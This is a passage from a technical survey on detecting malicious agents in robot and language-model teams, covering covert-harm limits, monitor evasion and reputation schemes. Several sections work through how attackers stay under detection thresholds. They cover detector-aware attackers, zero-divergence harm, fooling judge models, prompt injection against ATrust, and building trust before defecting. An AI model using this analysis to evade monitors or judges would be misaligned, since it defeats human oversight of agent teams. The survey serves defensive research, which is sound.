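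| Rounds | Single rewards, range 7 to 13 | Average, exact baseline | Average, tolerance of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 300 | 36 | 46 |
| 1,000 | 3,000 | 114 | 214 |
| 10,000 | 30,000 | 361 | 1,361 |
| 100,000 | 300,000 | 1,141 | 11,141 |

After about 1,300 rounds, most of the permitted harm comes from the tolerance. Watching for longer brings the permitted loss per round closer to 0.1 but never below it. The true limit could be twice as high, because if the honest mean is actually 10.1, an attacker can lower it to 9.9, which robot 1 has to accept as honest. Robot 1 can therefore be sure of eventually detecting a steady loss only if the loss exceeds $2e$.

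Robot 1 has to estimate the honest mean accurately before the mission. If it uses $m$ supervised practice rounds, the estimate has a standard deviation of $\sigma/\sqrt{m}$, and the harm becomes $3.61\,\sigma\sqrt{n + n^2/m}$. On a mission of 10,000 rounds, this is about 1,200 points after 1,000 practice rounds and 510 after 10,000. With $m$ fixed, the harm eventually grows in proportion to $n$ again. More practice doesn't help if the practice rooms were easier than the real ones.

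Engineers call this effect a signal-to-noise wall. *BCI-Walls* (2022) applies it to brain–computer interfaces, which must find a faint signal in a noisy recording. If the noise power is uncertain by a factor $\rho$ in either direction, no amount of averaging can reveal a signal whose power is below $\rho - 1/\rho$ times the noise power. With 10% uncertainty ($\rho = 1.1$), the wall is at about 19% of the noise power.

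Uncertainty about the noise level also undermines the square-root law for secret messages. According to *On Covert Communication with Noise Uncertainty* (2016), a sender can keep transmitting secretly at a constant rate if the warden is unsure of its own noise level. Proofs of the law therefore have to exclude any fixed uncertainty about the noise, as *Square-Root Law for Covert Communication with Warden-Favorable Side Information* (2026) does. The 2016 paper also criticises earlier work for assuming that the noise takes the worst possible value for the warden, which makes the sender look safer than it is. The limit of $2e$ has the same weakness, because an attacker usually can't know which way robot 1's baseline is wrong.

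Tolerating small deviations also makes large ones slower to find when an observer compares a whole pattern of behaviour with its baseline, such as how often a peer takes each action in each kind of room. *The Price of Tolerance in Distribution Testing* (Canonne, Jain and colleagues, 2021) calls exact knowledge of a baseline unrealistic, because models are wrong, measurements imprecise and datasets contaminated. The paper measures distance by adding up the differences in probability over all possible outcomes. With 10,000 outcomes, and ignoring constants, its formula gives about 400 observations to tell an exact match from a distance of 0.5. If the test must also accept distances up to 0.1, it needs between 800 and 4,400.

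### Divergence as a measure of detectability

Peers watch actions, positions and messages as well as rewards, so a general limit needs a measure that works for all of them. The usual choice is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. If $P$ is the distribution of what the peers observe under attack and $Q$ is the distribution when everyone is honest, then

$$D(P\|Q) = \mathbb{E}_P\left[\log\frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}\right].$$

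Under Bayes' rule, observing $x$ changes the log-odds of malice by the logarithm. The divergence $D$ is therefore the average evidence from one observation of a malicious peer. If the peer lowers the mean reward by $d$, then $D = d^2/2\sigma^2$. Evidence from independent rounds adds, so $n$ rounds provide $nD$ on average.

By Pinsker's inequality, no test's detection rate can exceed its false-alarm rate by more than $\sqrt{nD/2}$. *Steganalysis of Adaptive Covert Collusion in Tool-Using Agent Populations* (2026) calculates that a divergence of 0.005 keeps any test of a single decision within five percentage points of chance. Lowering a reward by 0.1 produces that divergence. Over 100 independent decisions the limit rises to 50 points, but it is a loose limit. At 1% false alarms, the average of 100 rewards would detect the 0.1 shortfall only about 9% of the time.

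If the attacker has to keep the total evidence $nD$ below some constant $C$, it can lower the mean by at most $\sigma\sqrt{2C/n}$ per round, or $\sigma\sqrt{2Cn}$ over all $n$ rounds, which is the square-root law.

Researchers don't all use "stealthy" in this sense. Bai, Pasqualetti and Gupta (2017), in *Data-Injection Attacks in Stochastic Control Systems*, call an attack strictly stealthy if the divergence is zero, and $\epsilon$-stealthy if the divergence stays below $\epsilon$ per step on average. *Attacks on Perception-Based Control Systems* (2022) limits the total divergence instead, and notes that under a per-step limit the evidence keeps growing, so a long enough record may expose the attack. Harm can grow in proportion to time under a per-step limit, but only with the square root of time under a limit on the total.

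In *Quickest Change Detection in Discrete-Time in Presence of a Covert Adversary*, Ramtin, Nain and Towsley (2026) extend their CUSUM result to divergence. An attacker with a fixed divergence $D$ triggers an alarm after about $(\log A)/D$ rounds, so making false alarms much rarer delays its detection only a little. To stay hidden for a time proportional to $A$, it has to reduce its divergence in proportion to $1/A$. They find that if the harm per round is $D^\rho$, with $\rho$ between 0 and 1, the maximum total harm grows as $A^{1-\rho}$. A lower mean reward corresponds to $\rho = 1/2$, so total harm again grows as the square root of $A$. As $\rho$ approaches 0, the attacker can do the same harm with less visible change, and the maximum total harm becomes nearly proportional to $A$.

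### Harm that leaves no trace

In some teams an attacker can do harm with a divergence of exactly zero. *Covert Adversarial Actuators in Finite MDPs* (Santi, Chen and colleagues, 2025) studies a controller that sends each action to an actuator to carry out. A compromised actuator may carry out a different action. The controller sees every state that follows but learns the average reward only at the end. Both sides know the rules of the process, and the attacker also knows the controller's policy.

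Suppose robot 1 can follow robot 5 on a map but can't see what it does in each room. A thorough search of a room earns 5 points and a superficial one earns 4. Both take a minute, and after either search, robot 5 goes to the next room on the left 80% of the time and the one on the right 20% of the time. If robot 5 always searches superficially, the team loses a point per room, but robot 5 moves just as an honest robot would, so robot 1 can't detect the difference however long it watches.

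If a third way to search earned only 3 points and led left or right equally often, the team would lose more points by using it, but its route would change. In the long run, each additional room reduces the chance of missing it by about 18%.

Santi and colleagues prove that the controller eventually detects with certainty any attacker that changes the probability of a transition between states, but never does better than guessing if the attacker changes none of these probabilities. This is because the observed frequency of each transition approaches its true probability as the record of states gets longer.

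A mixture of actions can look the same as another action even if no single action in the mixture does. Over many visits, a search that leads left half the time looks the same as an even mixture of one that always leads left and one that always leads right. Covert communication has a similar exception. In *Fundamental Limits of Communication with Low Probability of Detection*, Wang, Wornell and Zheng (2015) prove the square-root law for channels with a finite set of signals, on the condition that no mixture of the non-silent signals looks the same as silence.

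A designer can look for these blind spots in advance. An attacker can't change its behaviour undetected in a given state if the actions' next-state probabilities are linearly independent, meaning that no action's probabilities are a weighted combination of the others'. If there are more actions than possible next states, the actions' probabilities can't all be independent, and undetectable harm may be possible. Santi and colleagues suggest that a controller might prefer a policy with a slightly lower reward if the policies that an observer couldn't distinguish from it would do less damage.

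How much harm goes unnoticed depends on what the observer can see. If robot 1 also received the pair's reward after every room, with the usual standard deviation of 1, it would notice the missing point after about 14 rooms. If it could see the searches, one superficial search might be enough to alert it. In a larger team with a shared reward, the loss would still show up in the total, but the map wouldn't help identify which robot had caused it.

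Santi and colleagues split the attacker's harm into a part that stays hidden and a part that gradually reveals the attacker. The hidden part grows in proportion to time and plays the same role as $e\,n$ in the earlier formula, even though the controller's baseline is perfect.

A controller that doesn't know the attacker's policy also needs a tolerance. Santi and colleagues' test for this case raises an alarm when the observed transitions diverge from the expected ones by more than a threshold $\eta$. The probability of a false alarm then shrinks exponentially, at rate $\eta$, as the record gets longer, and no other test that meets this standard is better at reducing missed attacks. But requiring false alarms to fall this fast means that, even with an unlimited record, the test accepts every attacker whose divergence stays below $\eta$.

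### Detection with learned values

An agent trained by reinforcement learning often has no model of how the world works, only estimates of how much future reward each action will bring. *Fundamental Limits of Man-in-the-Middle Attack Detection in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Rani and Franceschetti, 2026) examines what such an agent can detect. The attacker is outside the team and sits between the agent and the world. It takes over the real system and sends the agent false reports about the system's state. It generates these reports from a model of the world that it learned by eavesdropping.

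The agent computes a temporal-difference error at each step and averages these errors separately for each combination of state and action. If its value estimates are off by at most $\epsilon$ and its discount factor is $\gamma$, each average settles within $(1+\gamma)\epsilon$ of zero when there is no attack, so the agent uses that as its alarm threshold. The mistakes in the attacker's model shift the averages. Rani and Franceschetti call the smallest of these shifts, over all combinations, the minimum value drift $\Phi_{\min}$, and prove that the agent can count on detecting the attack without false alarms if

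$$\Phi_{\min} > 2(1+\gamma)\,\epsilon.$$

With $\gamma = 0.9$ and value estimates that may be off by 0.5, the drift has to exceed 1.9. As in $2e$, the factor of 2 appears because the agent's error raises the threshold and can also hide part of the shift. An attacker who is active a fraction $\nu$ of the time shifts the averages by only $\nu$ times as much, so an attack during a quarter of the steps needs four times the drift.

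Rani and Franceschetti describe the condition as necessary and sufficient, but it is necessary only for the guarantee. The algorithm raises an alarm if the largest average crosses the threshold, whereas the condition concerns the smallest shift, so the algorithm could catch many attacks that don't meet the condition.

The agent can improve its position by learning for longer, but so can the attacker. Rani and Franceschetti prove that the agent's learning time has to grow in proportion to the attacker's learning time multiplied by $(1+\gamma)^2/(1-\gamma)^3$. They tested this on a random walk with 11 positions and $\gamma = 0.4$, running 1,000 trials for each combination of learning times. The boundary between likely and unlikely detection was close to a straight line, as the theorem predicts. Agents that plan further ahead need much more learning time, since raising $\gamma$ from 0.4 to 0.9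 makes the multiplier about 400 times as large.

These results only partly apply to a malicious peer. The man in the middle can be detected through mistakes in its model of the world. Robot 5 acts in the real world, so what robot 1 observes directly always follows the true transition probabilities and contains no such mistakes. Robot 1 has to look for a change in robot 5's behaviour instead, and errors in robot 1's own value estimates would still limit how small a change it could detect.

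## Attackers that know the test, and the defences against them

The square-root limit describes how much harm an attacker can do without a test detecting it, but the attacker still has to find a way to do that harm. Kazari and colleagues gave an attacker access to the detector it had to evade and examined whether it could learn to cause harm undetected.

The attackers in most of the earlier tests had no reason to hide. *Towards Comprehensive Testing on the Robustness of Cooperative Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes such an attacker in StarCraft. The attacker stays behind its team while the others fight, which disrupts their decisions and leads to their defeat. It then walks forward and dies. A peer that can predict honest play should easily spot this behaviour.

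### Rewarding an attacker for looking normal

A detector-aware attacker can see the normality scores that its peers compute for it. It tries to minimize the team's reward but is penalized when its scores look abnormal. With no penalty, it is the unconstrained attacker of the earlier tests, while a very large penalty makes it behave almost honestly.

In the 2023 study, the attacker aimed to keep its expected score above every peer's alarm threshold at every step. It could still be detected, because scores fluctuate and an attacker whose expected score is just above the threshold will sometimes fall below it. To make the problem solvable, Kazari and colleagues relaxed the condition so that it applied only to a long-run average. They proved that the best attack under the relaxed condition does at least as much harm as any attack that meets the original one. A team that found this attack would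 therefore know the most harm it could suffer from attackers of this kind. But the researchers searched for it with reinforcement learning, which may settle on a less harmful attack, so their experiments show how much harm some attackers can do, which may be less than the best attack could do.

In three of the four tasks, attackers had to do less harm to become harder to detect. In the ten-unit StarCraft battle, peers caught both the unconstrained attacker and one with a small penalty in under ten steps on average. With a larger penalty, the attacker's score hardly dropped when the attack began, but the team won more often.

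The exception was the foraging task, where one attacker did as much harm as the unconstrained attacker. Its peers detected it in only about 20% of episodes, even though an alarm from any one peer counted as a detection.

Kazari and colleagues suggest two possible reasons. The agents' observations may be too weakly related for any agent to predict what another should do. Or the task may require such precise coordination that a small change in one agent's behaviour ruins the result. For example, if robot 5 and another robot are lifting a beam together and robot 5 lets go a second early, the beam falls, even though robot 5 behaved normally the rest of the time. The experiment doesn't show which reason applies.

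### How much harm the attackers kept

Kazari and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2025 with their detector for continuous actions. That detector also flags peers that are too predictable, so the penalty now applied to the distance between the attacker's score and the honest mean in either direction. The table gives the team's average reward for each attack, with the detector's AUC in brackets.

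| Task | No attack | Unconstrained attack | Detector-aware, smaller penalty | Detector-aware, larger penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiwalker | −12.7 | −107.6 (0.996) | −96.9 (0.929) | −89.6 (0.954) |
| Tag | 101.8 | 64.9 (0.993) | 65.1 (0.988) | 69.2 (0.968) |
| World Comm | 37.6 | 26.7 (0.995) | 27.8 (0.992) | 30.1 (0.912) |
| Pistonball | 228.6 | 83.1 (0.999) | 95.5 (0.907) | 139.3 (0.876) |

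With the smaller penalty, attackers did 89% to 99% as much harm as the unconstrained attacker, and with the larger one, 61% to 88% as much. In Multiwalker, the larger penalty reduced the harm but made the attacker easier to detect. This may be because the penalty applies to each score separately, while the detector adds scores up. A small shift that always goes in the same direction adds little to the penalty at each step but accumulates in the detector's running sum.

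The Pistonball results are hard to reconcile with Kazari and colleagues' claim that only low-impact attacks can escape detection. The attacker with the smaller penalty made the team lose 133 of its 229 points, while the AUC fell from 0.999 to 0.907.

The random attack in Tag is a clearer counterexample, although it ignores the detector. It reduced the team's reward from 101.8 to 68.1, 91% of the harm done by the unconstrained attacker, and the AUC was only 0.843. It therefore did more harm than the detector-aware attacker with the larger penalty and was also harder to detect. In World Comm, the random attack did almost the same harm as that detector-aware attacker, with an AUC of 0.677 against 0.912.

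The trained attackers were not the worst case, because an attacker that knew the detector could at least have chosen its actions at random. The most harmful attack in each task was also the easiest to detect, but a team can't rely on this tendency as a rule.

Keeping the detector secret probably wouldn't help much either. The same attackers, trained only against the Gaussian detector, also lowered the AUC of the discrete one in three of the four tasks. In Multiwalker, for example, the AUC fell from 0.972 against the unconstrained attacker to 0.818 and 0.788. Both detectors learn what honest behaviour looks like, so an attacker that imitates it to evade one will also be harder to detect with the other.

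### Why a high AUC can hide a low detection rate

AUC averages the detection rate over every false-alarm rate from 0% to 100%, but a team that blocks peers can tolerate only the lowest of these. Two detectors with an AUC of 0.907 can perform completely differently at those low rates. One might catch 81% of attacks without any false alarms and guess on the rest. Another might give 9.3% of clean episodes higher suspicion scores than any attack, so it would catch nothing until the team accepted a false-alarm rate of 9.3%.

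Most detectors fall in between. If scores follow normal distributions with the same spread in clean and attacked episodes, each AUC corresponds to one detection rate at a given false-alarm rate.

| AUC | Attack with this AUC | Detection at 1% false alarms | Detection at 5% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.993 | Tag, unconstrained | 87% | 97% |
| 0.968 | Tag, larger penalty | 62% | 83% |
| 0.907 | Pistonball, smaller penalty | 32% | 59% |
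| 0.876 | Pistonball, larger penalty | 24% | 50% |
| 0.843 | Tag, random | 18% | 41% |

On this assumption, a team that accepted a false-alarm rate of 1% would miss the Pistonball attacker with the smaller penalty in two out of three episodes. The real rates depend on the shape of each detector's curve.

Murimi avoids choosing a threshold by giving the detector the share of traffic lights that are compromised. The detector then flags that share of the lights, starting with the most suspicious. A team in the field wouldn't know the share, and Murimi leaves the choice of a threshold to future work.

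These rates are for single episodes, but a reputation score can combine several. If the attacker with an AUC of 0.876 attacks in five missions, and the evidence from each is independent, averaging the five scores raises detection at a 1% false-alarm rate from 24% to about 91%. By then, however, the team has already suffered the harm from all five attacks.

### Pooling observers

Suppose five robots watch robot 6, and each detects an attack 20% of the time with a 1% false-alarm rate. If their errors are independent and any one of them can raise the alarm, the team detects $1 - 0.8^5 = 67\%$ of attacks, with a false-alarm rate of $1 - 0.99^5 = 4.9\%$. Part of the improvement comes from accepting more false alarms, so a fair comparison allows a single observer the same false-alarm rate. The table makes this comparison, again assuming normally distributed scores.

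| Rule | Detection | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| One observer | 20% | 1% |
| One observer with a more sensitive threshold | 43% | 4.9% |
| Any one of five | 67% | 4.9% |
| At least two of five | 26% | 0.1% |
| Average of all five scores | 84% | 1% |

Averaging works best because it also uses evidence that was too weak to make any single observer raise an alarm. Requiring two observers, which Kazari and colleagues suggested but didn't test, does better than requiring one in both columns. It also stops a single malicious observer from getting an honest robot blocked. Averaging needs protection against this too, such as a limit on how far one report can move the average.

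All of these gains shrink if the observers see the same things. With a correlation of 0.5 between their scores, averaging them detects about 34% of attacks instead of 84%. If their scores are identical, five observers are no better than one. This calculation can't raise the 20% detection rate in the foraging task either, because that rate already counts an alarm from any peer.

*Crowd Vetting* (Mallmann-Trenn, Cavorsi and Gil, 2020) tests pooled verdicts against an attacker that uses a radio to pose as many robots. Each honest robot judges its neighbours for several rounds from the physical properties of their signals, then shares its verdicts and takes a majority vote among the neighbours it trusts. In simulations where every robot could hear every other, ten honest robots needed 22 rounds without sharing, and 10 with it, to have at least an even chance that all the verdicts were correct.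 With 1,000 honest robots, it took 43 rounds without sharing and 6 with it. A robot working alone needs longer in a bigger team because it has more peers to judge correctly, but a robot that shares also gains more voters.

For every two honest robots, the simulations included one malicious robot that didn't fake any identities. These malicious robots' signals looked normal, so the method couldn't detect them, but they could only vote dishonestly. Pooling strengthens weak evidence, but it doesn't help when an attacker leaves no evidence. It also fails if such attackers outnumber the honest robots among two robots' common neighbours. *Dynamic Crowd Vetting* (2023) extends the method to moving robots, whose neighbours change between rounds.

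### Using actions and rewards together

An attacker that imitates honest actions still wants the reward to fall, so a defence can test for that drop. Suppose the action scores of attacked and clean episodes differ by 1.42 standard deviations, as an AUC of 0.843 implies, and their rewards differ by 1 standard deviation. At a 1% false-alarm rate, testing the action scores alone detects 18% of attacks, and testing the rewards alone detects 9%. If the two are independent, the best combined test detects 28%. The action scores are still needed to identify the responsible peer.

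Alon and colleagues tested such a combination against an opponent that knew the checks in the deception games described earlier, but those games had only two players. For teams of language models, *Securing Multi-Agent Systems Against Corruptions via Node Contribution Backpropagation* (2025) scores agents by their contributions. It reports that the method stayed robust in tests that included attackers that know the system, mix correct answers with incorrect ones and tamper with the scoring.

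A reward test can't detect harm that the reward doesn't measure. *Vulnerability Analysis for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Zhu, Jiang and Kong, 2026) describes an attack on teams that had learned to earn rewards while keeping a separate safety cost low. The attacker slightly alters what some agents observe so that their own policies choose unsafe actions, and accounts for how the unaffected agents will try to compensate. In one test, attacking three of the six agents controlling a simulated robotic hand raised the safety cost from 0 to 21.4, while the reward rose slightly, from 618.7 to 626.6.

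Zhu and colleagues propose monitoring safety costs as well as rewards but don't test this. They also count an attack as stealthy if the reward doesn't fall, so their results don't show whether peers watching the agents' actions would have noticed the attack.

### Checks that an attacker can't predict

An independent check compares a peer's work with the right answer rather than with a prediction of normal behaviour. In the warehouse, another robot could search a room again after robot 5 has reported it empty. If the team rechecks a random 5% of rooms and a recheck always exposes a bad search, the team catches robot 5 after an average of 20 bad searches, including the one that exposes it. Spreading the bad searches over a longer mission doesn't increase that average. By contrast, the harm an attacker can do without a statistical test detecting it grows with the square root of the mission's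 length.

The attacker mustn't know which rooms the team will recheck until it has reported them. Gorbunov, Borzunov and colleagues (2021), in *Secure Distributed Training at Scale*, built a system on this principle for computers that train a neural network together. At each step, every computer calculates how the network should change:

1. Each computer publishes a fingerprint of its result, so that it can't alter the result later.
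2. The computers combine their results, using a rule that limits how far any one of them can move the total.
3. They jointly draw a random number that none of them can predict or control. It selects a checker and a computer to be checked.
4. The checker repeats the other computer's calculation and accuses it if the results differ.
5. After an accusation, all the computers repeat the calculation. They ban the accused if its result was wrong, and the accuser if it was right.

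Step 5 prevents a malicious minority from gaining by false accusations. A computer can have another removed for misconduct that nobody can check by recalculating, such as not answering in time, but only by leaving as well. Each time a malicious computer does this to an honest one, the malicious share falls. If seven of 16 computers are malicious, for example, removing one of each leaves six of 14.

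Gorbunov and colleagues tested the system on an image-recognition task with seven malicious computers out of 16. Malicious checkers never accused anyone. With a strict limit on influence and one checker per step, the network recovered from every attack except one. In that attack, the malicious computers colluded to shift the result while staying within the normal variation between computers. To recover from it, the network needed two checkers per step, which used an eighth of the team's computing power. The system usually banned all the attackers within 150 steps.

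Checking all the work takes more computing power. *SENTINEL* (2026) gives the example of 320 computers, half of which repeat the work of the other half. This catches every attack the paper considers but halves the training speed.

*PoCQ* (2026) assigns checkers by a public calculation from the previous entry in a shared record, so no participant can influence who checks its work. But anyone can repeat the calculation, so a malicious participant might wait to cheat until its accomplices are the checkers. Choosing the checkers at random after participants have committed to their results prevents this.

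Robots cannot repeat a search as exactly as computers can repeat a calculation. A second search of a room may find a survivor who has only just called out, or miss one who was there all along. A failed check is therefore strong evidence, but not proof, so the team should count it as a very bad outcome in the robot's reputation score instead of banning the robot at once.

### Watching the steps that matter most

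The foraging result suggests watching more closely wherever a small deviation does a lot of harm. Suppose a mission has 100 steps. Each unit of deviation does 5 points of harm at ten of them and 1 point at the other 90. Honest deviations average zero, with a standard deviation of 1. If robot 1 adds up the raw deviations, robot 5 can deviate only at the ten steps where deviation does the most harm, and do about 181 points of harm before the sum reveals it with 90% probability, at a 1% false alarm rate. If robot 1 first multiplies each deviation by the harm per unit at that step, the sum measures the harm itself, and the limit is about 67 points however robot 5 distributes its deviations.

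Unpredictable checks can follow the same principle. If a bad search does 1 point of harm in a corridor and 10 in an office, the team could recheck 2% of corridors and 20% of offices. Robot 5 would then do 50 points of harm on average before being caught in either place.

Kazari and colleagues' studies give a reason to try this but don't test it. The main difficulty is knowing in advance how much harm a small change would do at each step. A team trained by reinforcement learning may already have estimates of this harm in the action values that the gradient attack exploits. The victim's peers could use a copy of these values to find the steps where small changes matter. Where the estimates are wrong, though, the attacker will find steps where changes do more harm than the team expects.

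### Limiting any one peer's influence

The team can also arrange its work so that no single peer can do much harm, whether or not anyone detects that peer. In the warehouse, the team could require two robots to agree before it declares an office empty. The bandit algorithms described earlier similarly limit harm by restricting how often an agent takes advice from a peer whose advice has failed.

Gorbunov and colleagues' results show that a limit on influence isn't enough by itself. A loose limit left the network most vulnerable to large false results. A strict limit protected against those but left the network more vulnerable to the covert attack, in which each false result was small enough to pass. The strict limit also reduced the network's accuracy by 0.6% on average when nobody was attacking.

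Limits on individuals also weaken when several peers work together. Zhu and colleagues prove an upper bound on the safety cost that one step of their attack can add. The bound grows in proportion to the size of the changes to each agent's observations, but with the square of the number of agents attacked. In their test with the robotic hand, the safety cost rose more slowly than the bound allows, from 8.3 with one agent attacked to 10.7 with two and 21.4 with three.

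*Covenant-72B* (2026) describes a training run for a 72-billion-parameter language model that combined several defences. In each round, a validator measured how much some participants' contributions improved the model on a small sample of data. It kept a ranking across rounds, so that one lucky or unlucky round mattered less, and the system rescaled contributions so that none could dominate. Participants lost points if their contributions improved the model more on random data than on the data they were supposed to use.

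For the robots, the most useful combination may be to let a flag trigger a check instead of a block. If any one of five observers can raise a flag, the false alarm rate is 4.9%. That would be too high for expelling robots, but it would add only about five checks per hundred clean missions. The team would still need some random checks, because an attacker that could see its own scores would know when it was safe from checks triggered by flags.

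## Reputation in teams of language-model agents

A robot team can count the square metres it has searched, but language models that write a program or answer a question together often have no such number. Something therefore has to judge their work before an update rule can score each agent. A verifier can check whether an answer is right, for example by running a program on test cases. A judge model, which is another language model, can grade the work. The agents can also rate each other, but this allows the attacker to submit ratings too.

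### When the judge is wrong

When a judge makes random mistakes, a reputation score can still separate honest agents from malicious ones, but it needs more tasks to do so. Suppose an honest agent answers correctly 90% of the time, a malicious one 50% of the time, and the judge's verdict on any answer is right 80% of the time. The honest agent then gets good verdicts for 74% of its answers and the malicious one for 50%. The gap shrinks from 40 percentage points to 24, so telling the two apart takes between three and four times as many tasks.

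Suppose the malicious agent learns to word its wrong answers so that the judge accepts 80% of them instead of 20%. It then gets good verdicts for 80% of all its answers, more than the honest agent does. The team wrongly ranks it above the honest agent, and further tasks make the team more confident in that ranking.

Judges can also miss differences that matter for trust. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026) points out that benchmarks give the same score to an agent that computed a value and one that made up a plausible value. They also don't distinguish an agent that admits failure from one that fails and claims success. In the paper's audit of 108 professional tasks and 66 command-line tasks, far fewer results passed all four additional kinds of check than the benchmark scores suggested.

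A judge that reads an attacker's text can also be persuaded by it. *ATrust* (2026) describes a defence in which an agent decides which sources of information to trust, and tests it on attacks that hide instructions in what the agent reads. The attacks succeeded 50.2% of the time without the defence and 3.6% with it. When the attackers added a sentence declaring all the sources trusted and useful, the success rate against the defence rose to 12.1%. *ATrust* scores sources rather than peers, but a model that grades its peers has to read what they wrote, so it faces the same problem.

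An agent can sometimes judge a peer from their past interactions. In *Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough*, language models negotiated repeatedly and rated one another after each game. Some gave feedback that was used to compute a beta score, some graded their counterparts on five fixed measures, and others chose their own criteria. The agents with explicit trust scores identified the adversary within a few games.

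### Mutual ratings in DRF

DRF, the framework by Lou et al., relies on peer ratings. A core agent hands out tasks, so the team isn't fully decentralised, but the scores come from the other members:

1. Each agent that wants to take part names a price.
2. The core agent selects a few of them, using their reputations and prices.
3. Every selected agent proposes a solution, and the others grade it out of 100.
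4. The core agent averages the grades, giving more weight to graders with better reputations.
5. It raises or lowers each agent's reputation, depending on whether the average reaches a threshold set for the task.

If $g_{ji}$ is the grade that agent $j$ gives agent $i$, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, and $r_j$ is the reputation of $j$, then the average in step 4 is

$$w_i = \sum_j \frac{e^{r_j}}{\sum_k e^{r_k}}\; g_{ji}.$$

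Weighting grades by the exponential of the grader's reputation gives less protection than it seems to. Reputations lie between 0 and 1, so an agent with a reputation of 0 still has 37% as much weight as one with a reputation of 1. Suppose a malicious agent's answer deserves 0.2 and gets that grade from an honest agent with a reputation of 0.9, while an accomplice with a reputation of 0.1 gives it 1. The weighted average of the two grades is about 0.45.

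The update has one rule for each direction:

$$r_i \leftarrow \begin{cases} r_i + \alpha\, w_i\,(1-r_i) & \text{if } w_i \text{ reaches the threshold},\\ r_i - \beta\, w_i\, r_i & \text{otherwise}.\end{cases}$$

Lou et al. set both $\alpha$ and $\beta$ to 0.1 and start every agent at 0.5. An answer graded 0.9 raises a newcomer's reputation to 0.545. The rule for lowering reputation is odd, because the penalty grows with the grade $w_i$, so a worse answer lowers reputation less. A poor answer graded 0.5 lowers a newcomer's reputation to 0.475, but a useless one graded 0.1 lowers it only to 0.495. An agent that always got 0.1 would take 69 tasks to lose half its reputation.

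Lou et al. say that agents should lose more reputation for worse answers, so the formula is probably a misprint. Replacing $w_i$ with $1-w_i$ in the lowering rule would match their description, and the same agent would then lose half its reputation in eight tasks.

To select agents, DRF adapts the upper confidence bound from the bandit algorithms described earlier. Each agent gets the index

$$\delta\, r_i + (1-\delta)\, c_i + \sqrt{\frac{\gamma \ln N}{n_i}},$$

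where $c_i$ is its price, $n_i$ is how often the core agent has selected it, $N$ is the total number of selections, and $\gamma = 2$. The price has a plus sign here, which would favour expensive agents. This is presumably another misprint, since the stated aim is to find cheap ones.

The last term, which encourages exploration, fades slowly. Suppose that after 30 tasks, with three agents selected for each, a trusted agent with a reputation of 0.8 has worked 20 times and a distrusted one with 0.4 has worked five times. With $\delta = 0.7$ and equal prices, the distrusted agent's index is higher by about 0.4, so the core agent selects it first. This may be reasonable when the worst outcome is a weak answer, but it is harmful if the rarely used agent is an attacker.

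Agents whose reputation reaches 0.9 skip this ranking and join automatically. A newcomer reaches that threshold after 18 answers graded 0.9. Lou et al. describe such agents as exempt from further reputation checks, though their published algorithm continues to update the scores. If a team stopped checking, an attacker could behave well for 18 tasks and then misbehave freely.

### What the DRF experiments show

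Lou et al. tested teams of 6, 12 and 18 agents, all running the language model DeepSeek-R1. They told about 30% of the agents to perform at low ability, 30% at high ability and the rest at medium ability. The core agent selected three agents at a time for HumanEval, a set of programming problems, and five for logic puzzles. The table compares DRF with DyLAN, in which agents also evaluate each other but can't exclude a poor performer from later rounds.

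| Agents available | Programming, DRF | Programming, DyLAN | Logic puzzles, DRF | Logic puzzles, DyLAN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 84.3% | 80.2% | 64.6% | 62.5% |
| 12 | 86.5% | 83.1% | 65.9% | 64.4% |
| 18 | 92.9% | 88.3% | 70.5% | 66.2% |

DRF did better in every case and had a lower average cost, although the costs were random numbers, not real charges. Both methods improved as the team grew, probably because a larger team has more strong agents to choose from. A team of six has only about two strong agents for three places, while a team of 18 has five or six.

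None of these experiments tests DRF against an attacker. The "malicious" agents were the low-ability ones, which gave wrong or simplistic answers from the start and did not try to build up a reputation. The grading prompt told every agent to be strict, so there were apparently no dishonest ratings. The results are good evidence that a model can recognise poor work by another copy of itself, at least when that copy has been told to do it.

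*DART* (2026) tests a system against three malicious agents that first earned trust and then misused it. They received 12.4% of all task assignments in the first 50 rounds. One agent's reputation fell from 0.50 to 0.06 within two rounds, and the system removed it in round 32. The other two mixed in honest work and lasted until rounds 41 and 50. The system removed no honest agents, and once all three attackers had gone, the task success rate returned to 99.8%. These attackers didn't adjust their behaviour to the removal threshold. Mixing in honest work kept them in the team for up to 18 extra rounds, so an attacker that did adjust could probably stay much longer.

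### MiniRep and the current answer

All these scores are based on an agent's past behavior, which helps an attacker with a good record. *MiniRep* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) addresses this problem in multi-agent debate, where several models answer the same question, may discuss it, and combine their answers into one.

In their example, ten agents have to find the centre of a circle, which is (3, −1). Seven honest agents answer correctly and three malicious ones answer (3, 1). If each malicious agent has built up a weight of 0.9 and each honest one has 0.35, the wrong answer wins the weighted vote by 2.7 to 2.45.

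MiniRep therefore examines the current answers before combining them. It gives each one a quality score, $q_i$. Normally three quarters of the score comes from a small language model trained to recognise correct answers, and one quarter comes from how well the answer agrees with the others. A separate small network looks for signs of manipulation, such as text that claims a false consensus, and contributes to a risk value $\rho_i$. The agent's weight is then

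$$w_i = h_i \times \exp\!\big(3(q_i - q_{\text{med}}) - 8\rho_i\big) \times m_i,$$

where $h_i$ is the weight it has earned from past tasks and $q_{\text{med}}$ is the median quality of the current answers. The multiplier $m_i$ is normally 1. It drops to 0.01 if the system blocks the current answer, and it falls by a further factor of 50 if the agent has been under suspicion recently.

Suppose the malicious answers in the example have a quality of 0.4 and a risk of 0.1, and the honest answers have a quality of 0.8 and a risk of 0.025. Each malicious weight falls from 0.9 to 0.12 and each honest weight from 0.35 to 0.29, so the correct answer now wins by about 2.0 to 0.4. If MiniRep blocks a malicious answer, its risk rises to at least 0.9 and its weight drops to about two millionths.

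MiniRep also limits the combined weight of agents that run the same underlying model, because copies tend to make the same mistakes. Three equal copies together get at most 1.11 times the weight of one. After the team settles on an answer, MiniRep updates each agent's record. A measure of recent quality moves 30% of the way towards a worse result but only 8% towards a better one, so agents again lose trust faster than they gain it.

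### How MiniRep compares with older scores

Zhang and colleagues ran ten agents, three of them malicious, on 100 tasks in each of three subjects: mathematics, programming and labelling the emotions in a text. They combined seven kinds of attack with four choices of which agents were malicious and four mixes of strong and weak models, giving 112 attack conditions per subject. The table gives average accuracy without and with an attack.

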